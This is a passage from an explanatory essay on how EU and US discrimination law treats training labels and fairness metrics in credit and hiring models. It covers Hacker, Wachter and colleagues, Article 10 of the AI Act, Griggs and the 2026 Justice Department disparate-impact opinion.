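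Hacker (2022), in *Discrimination and AI*, a set of slides for a legal workshop, argues that whether a company can justify a disparity depends on its source. If the disparity comes from wrong labels, an unrepresentative sample or a badly chosen target, the company generally has no justification. If it comes from unequal ground truth, the company can justify it as long as the data approximate reality. The lender would therefore have no justification in history (b), where it lost payment records, but would probably have one in history (c), where redlining led to real defaults. The distinction makes practical sense because refusing 200 people who would repay does not help the lender get repaid.

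A rejected job applicant will struggle to prove which history is true. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that the applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, although an employer's refusal to disclose any information could count as evidence of discrimination.

A dispute that Hacker discusses also shows that accurate records can be a poor measure. In 2020 the British government paid self-employed people grants based on their average profits over three years. The average included maternity leave, which lowered some women's grants. The High Court found no discrimination, because the disadvantage came from the women's lower past income. Hacker objects that the income figures were correct but covered the wrong periods, and that the government could have let women report their leave. The Court of Appeal later found indirect discrimination but accepted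 the government's justification.

The other case concerned Deliveroo, a delivery company whose software gave riders with better records an advantage in booking shifts. The software counted missed shifts but ignored good reasons for missing them, such as a sick child, a disability or a strike. A labour court in Bologna ruled that this was unjustified indirect discrimination.

These disputes were about what the records should represent. Past profits are a poor measure of a woman's normal earnings if she spent part of the period on leave. The lender's position in history (c) is stronger because it wants to know who will repay, and redlining affected repayment too.

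### Metrics that preserve or transform bias

Wachter and colleagues think EU law should make companies justify even accurate labels. They begin with the algorithm that England's exam regulator used in 2020, when school-leaving exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. Because the algorithm relied on each school's past results, it capped the marks of strong students at schools that had done badly. After a public outcry, officials raised marks in line with teachers' predictions. This removed the cap but did not address the inequalities that had contributed to some schools' poor results.

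Wachter and colleagues classify fairness metrics by whether a perfect classifier, for which Ŷ = Y in every case, is certain to satisfy them. Those it is certain to satisfy are bias-preserving, and the rest are bias-transforming. A model that perfectly copies the lender's labels always has error-rate parity and calibration, so both are bias-preserving. Its approval rates differ between the groups, so statistical parity is bias-transforming. Counterfactual fairness is also bias-transforming. They count 13 of the 20 metrics in a 2018 review as bias-preserving, but mark two of the 13 as conditional because a perfect classifier satisfies them only if it doesn't need the protected attribute.

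They connect this classification to two ideas of equality. Formal equality means treating like cases alike, while substantive equality also takes account of some groups' historical disadvantages. They cite legal scholars and the Court of Justice to argue that EU law aims at substantive equality.

An accurate model that satisfies a bias-preserving metric will often reproduce the disparities in its data. Wachter and colleagues argue that in a field with a known history of inequality, a claimant could use that history as evidence of disadvantage, and the company would then have to justify its model. To prove the model necessary, the company would have to show that no less harmful alternative would achieve its aim. They think a bias-transforming metric could be such an alternative, so the justification might fail.

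They do not consider bias-preserving metrics illegal. They accept these metrics for testing a model, for labels that can be known exactly, such as a biopsy result, and for disparities already legally justified. For other decisions in fields with a history of inequality, they prefer conditional statistical parity, which requires equal approval rates among people who are alike in a chosen respect, such as salary.

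### Objections to turning law into a metric

The necessity argument can be challenged because an alternative has to serve the company's aim as well as reduce the harm. Equal approval rates would not serve the lender's aim in history (c), because the additional borrowers would default. Wachter and colleagues themselves warn that such lending could worsen inequality.

Conditional parity can also leave the whole gap in place. If the lender conditions on savings, its savings model passes, because everyone with high savings gets a loan and nobody with low savings does, whatever their group. Without that condition, group B receives 33 percent of the approvals and 75 percent of the refusals. Redlining caused the difference in savings, yet the model passes a supposedly bias-transforming metric. Wachter and colleagues concede that developers may choose convenient conditions, and want them to publish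 their choices. A court would still have to decide whether savings are an acceptable condition.

Focusing on American law, Alice Xiang and Inioluwa Deborah Raji argue in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019) that fairness definitions are often based on misunderstandings of the legal concepts they use. Wachter and colleagues agree that no formula can replace a judge. European courts decide case by case, do not expect exact parity, and consider how many people a practice affects and how badly.

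It is also unclear how much substantive equality requires. The legal scholar Marc De Vos criticises lawmakers and the Court of Justice for never clearly defining its goals. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that the law has not established a general duty to take preventive action against inequality. Their account is therefore better evidence of where the law is heading than of what a lender must do now.

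### Limits on positive action

EU law also limits how a company may correct a disparity. *Marschall* (1997) concerned a German rule that favoured equally qualified women for promotion. The Court of Justice accepted it because the rule required an individual assessment of every candidate and allowed exceptions for men. The court was more lenient about earlier stages in *Badeck* (2000), where it accepted quotas for training places.

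Hacker infers that software may not automatically re-rank candidates by group in a final decision, and that a human generally has to review such changes. Companies have more freedom before that stage. Automatically applying a lower cut-off to group B would therefore be legally risky, while finding a fairer measure of creditworthiness than savings would be safer. Hacker would allow a model to favour an underrepresented group where skewed ground truth makes merit hard to compare. This argument is strongest for basic education and would apply to credit scoring and job applications only in exceptional cases.

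### What the AI Act asks of training data

Article 10 of the EU's 2024 AI Act sets data requirements for high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit scoring. Their training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose.

The lost payments in history (b) are errors. A file of only approved borrowers may not be representative of the people who apply. But the records in history (c) can meet all these requirements, because the 400 defaults happened. Changing them to "repaid" would introduce errors.

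Article 10 also requires developers to look for biases likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, and to take measures against them. This could cover history (c), but the developer would first have to know whether the disparity is unlawful. If a court would accept the lender's justification, the ban on discrimination gives no reason to change the data, although the reference to fundamental rights may be broader.

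These duties do not apply yet. Amendments to the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Until then, the lender is subject to ordinary discrimination law.

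The amendments also make it easier to look for bias. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces a new Article 4a, which lets developers and users of AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data would not work, and must later delete the sensitive data. The old permission covered only developers of high-risk systems.

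### Validating a hiring test in the United States

The American counterpart of indirect discrimination is disparate impact. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high-school diploma or a pass on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded black workers at a higher rate than white workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the job, so they were unlawful regardless of the employer's intentions.

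Congress wrote the disparate impact doctrine into Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991. A worker has to show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The National Women's Law Center (2026) gives the example of an employer showing that the practice predicts who will perform well. Even then, the worker can win by identifying an equally effective alternative that has less disparate impact and that the employer refuses to adopt.

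In the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, federal agencies explained how to prove that a test is job-related. One method is to check whether test scores predict employees' job performance, which makes the performance record the ground truth. That record may be biased, a concern also raised in the older debate over college grades.

Suppose the lender tests 100 of its loan officers from each group. In both groups 60 do the job well, but supervisors give good ratings to 60 in group A and only 40 in group B. If the test passes exactly the people with good ratings, B's pass rate is two-thirds of A's, below the four-fifths that the Guidelines use as a rule of thumb for adverse impact. But the validation study uses those ratings to measure job performance, so it shows a perfect match, and the supervisors' prejudice helps the lender defend the test.

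The Guidelines warn that subjective evaluations can be biased and tell employers to check performance measures for anything that would unfairly alter a group's scores. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected a validation study partly because supervisors had ranked workers by a vague standard. These safeguards help when ratings are wrong, but not when group B's officers actually perform less well because of worse schooling. The employer also cannot set a lower pass mark for group B, because the 1991 law forbids different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests.

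### The federal change of course

Since 2025 the federal government has turned against disparate impact. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) reports that an executive order in April 2025 told agencies to give disparate-impact cases lower priority. That September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, announced that it would end its disparate-impact investigations, according to a letter from Congressman Bobby Scott.

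The Justice Department went further on 9 June 2026, when its Office of Legal Counsel issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The opinion calls the EEOC's interpretation unconstitutional and limits liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It presumes that aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are job-related. Under this standard, an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and a worker must prove that the practice, not outside factors, caused the disparity.

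The opinion argues that fear of liability pushes employers to make decisions by race. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court held that this was itself intentional discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former EEOC leaders reply that the Court has never found claims of intentional discrimination and disparate impact incompatible, and that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence no other justice joined.

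If courts adopted the opinion's reading, they might never consider the loan officers' ratings, because the employer would not have to produce a validation study. Defenders of recorded outcomes want more than this reading requires, namely evidence that a score predicts something.

The EEOC is also withdrawing its older guidance. In October, it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, according to Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026). The guidance had included advice to employers that an arrest does not establish that someone committed a crime. The EEOC also sent the White House a proposal to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The government's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The rule would not bind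 the other agencies that use the Guidelines.

Title VII itself has not changed. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not end private lawsuits or claims under state law. In Illinois, for example, an amendment to the Human Rights Act has barred employers since January 2026 from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. A rejected loan officer can still sue, but can expect little help from the EEOC.

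### How the rules compare with the four views

| Legal rule or reading | Nearest view of labels |
|---|---|
| EU ban on direct discrimination | An accurate label can be the wrong standard |
| Indirect discrimination, as Hacker reads it | A label is a measurement |
| Indirect discrimination, as Wachter and colleagues read it | An accurate label can record an injustice |
| Article 10's requirements on errors and representativeness | A label is a measurement |
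| Test validation under the Uniform Guidelines | Recorded outcomes are the standard, once checked as measurements |
| The Justice Department's 2026 opinion | Recorded outcomes are the standard, but with little proof required |

None of these rules is based on the view that people construct every ground truth. *Albemarle* comes closest, because the Court wanted to know what the supervisors had meant by "a good worker".
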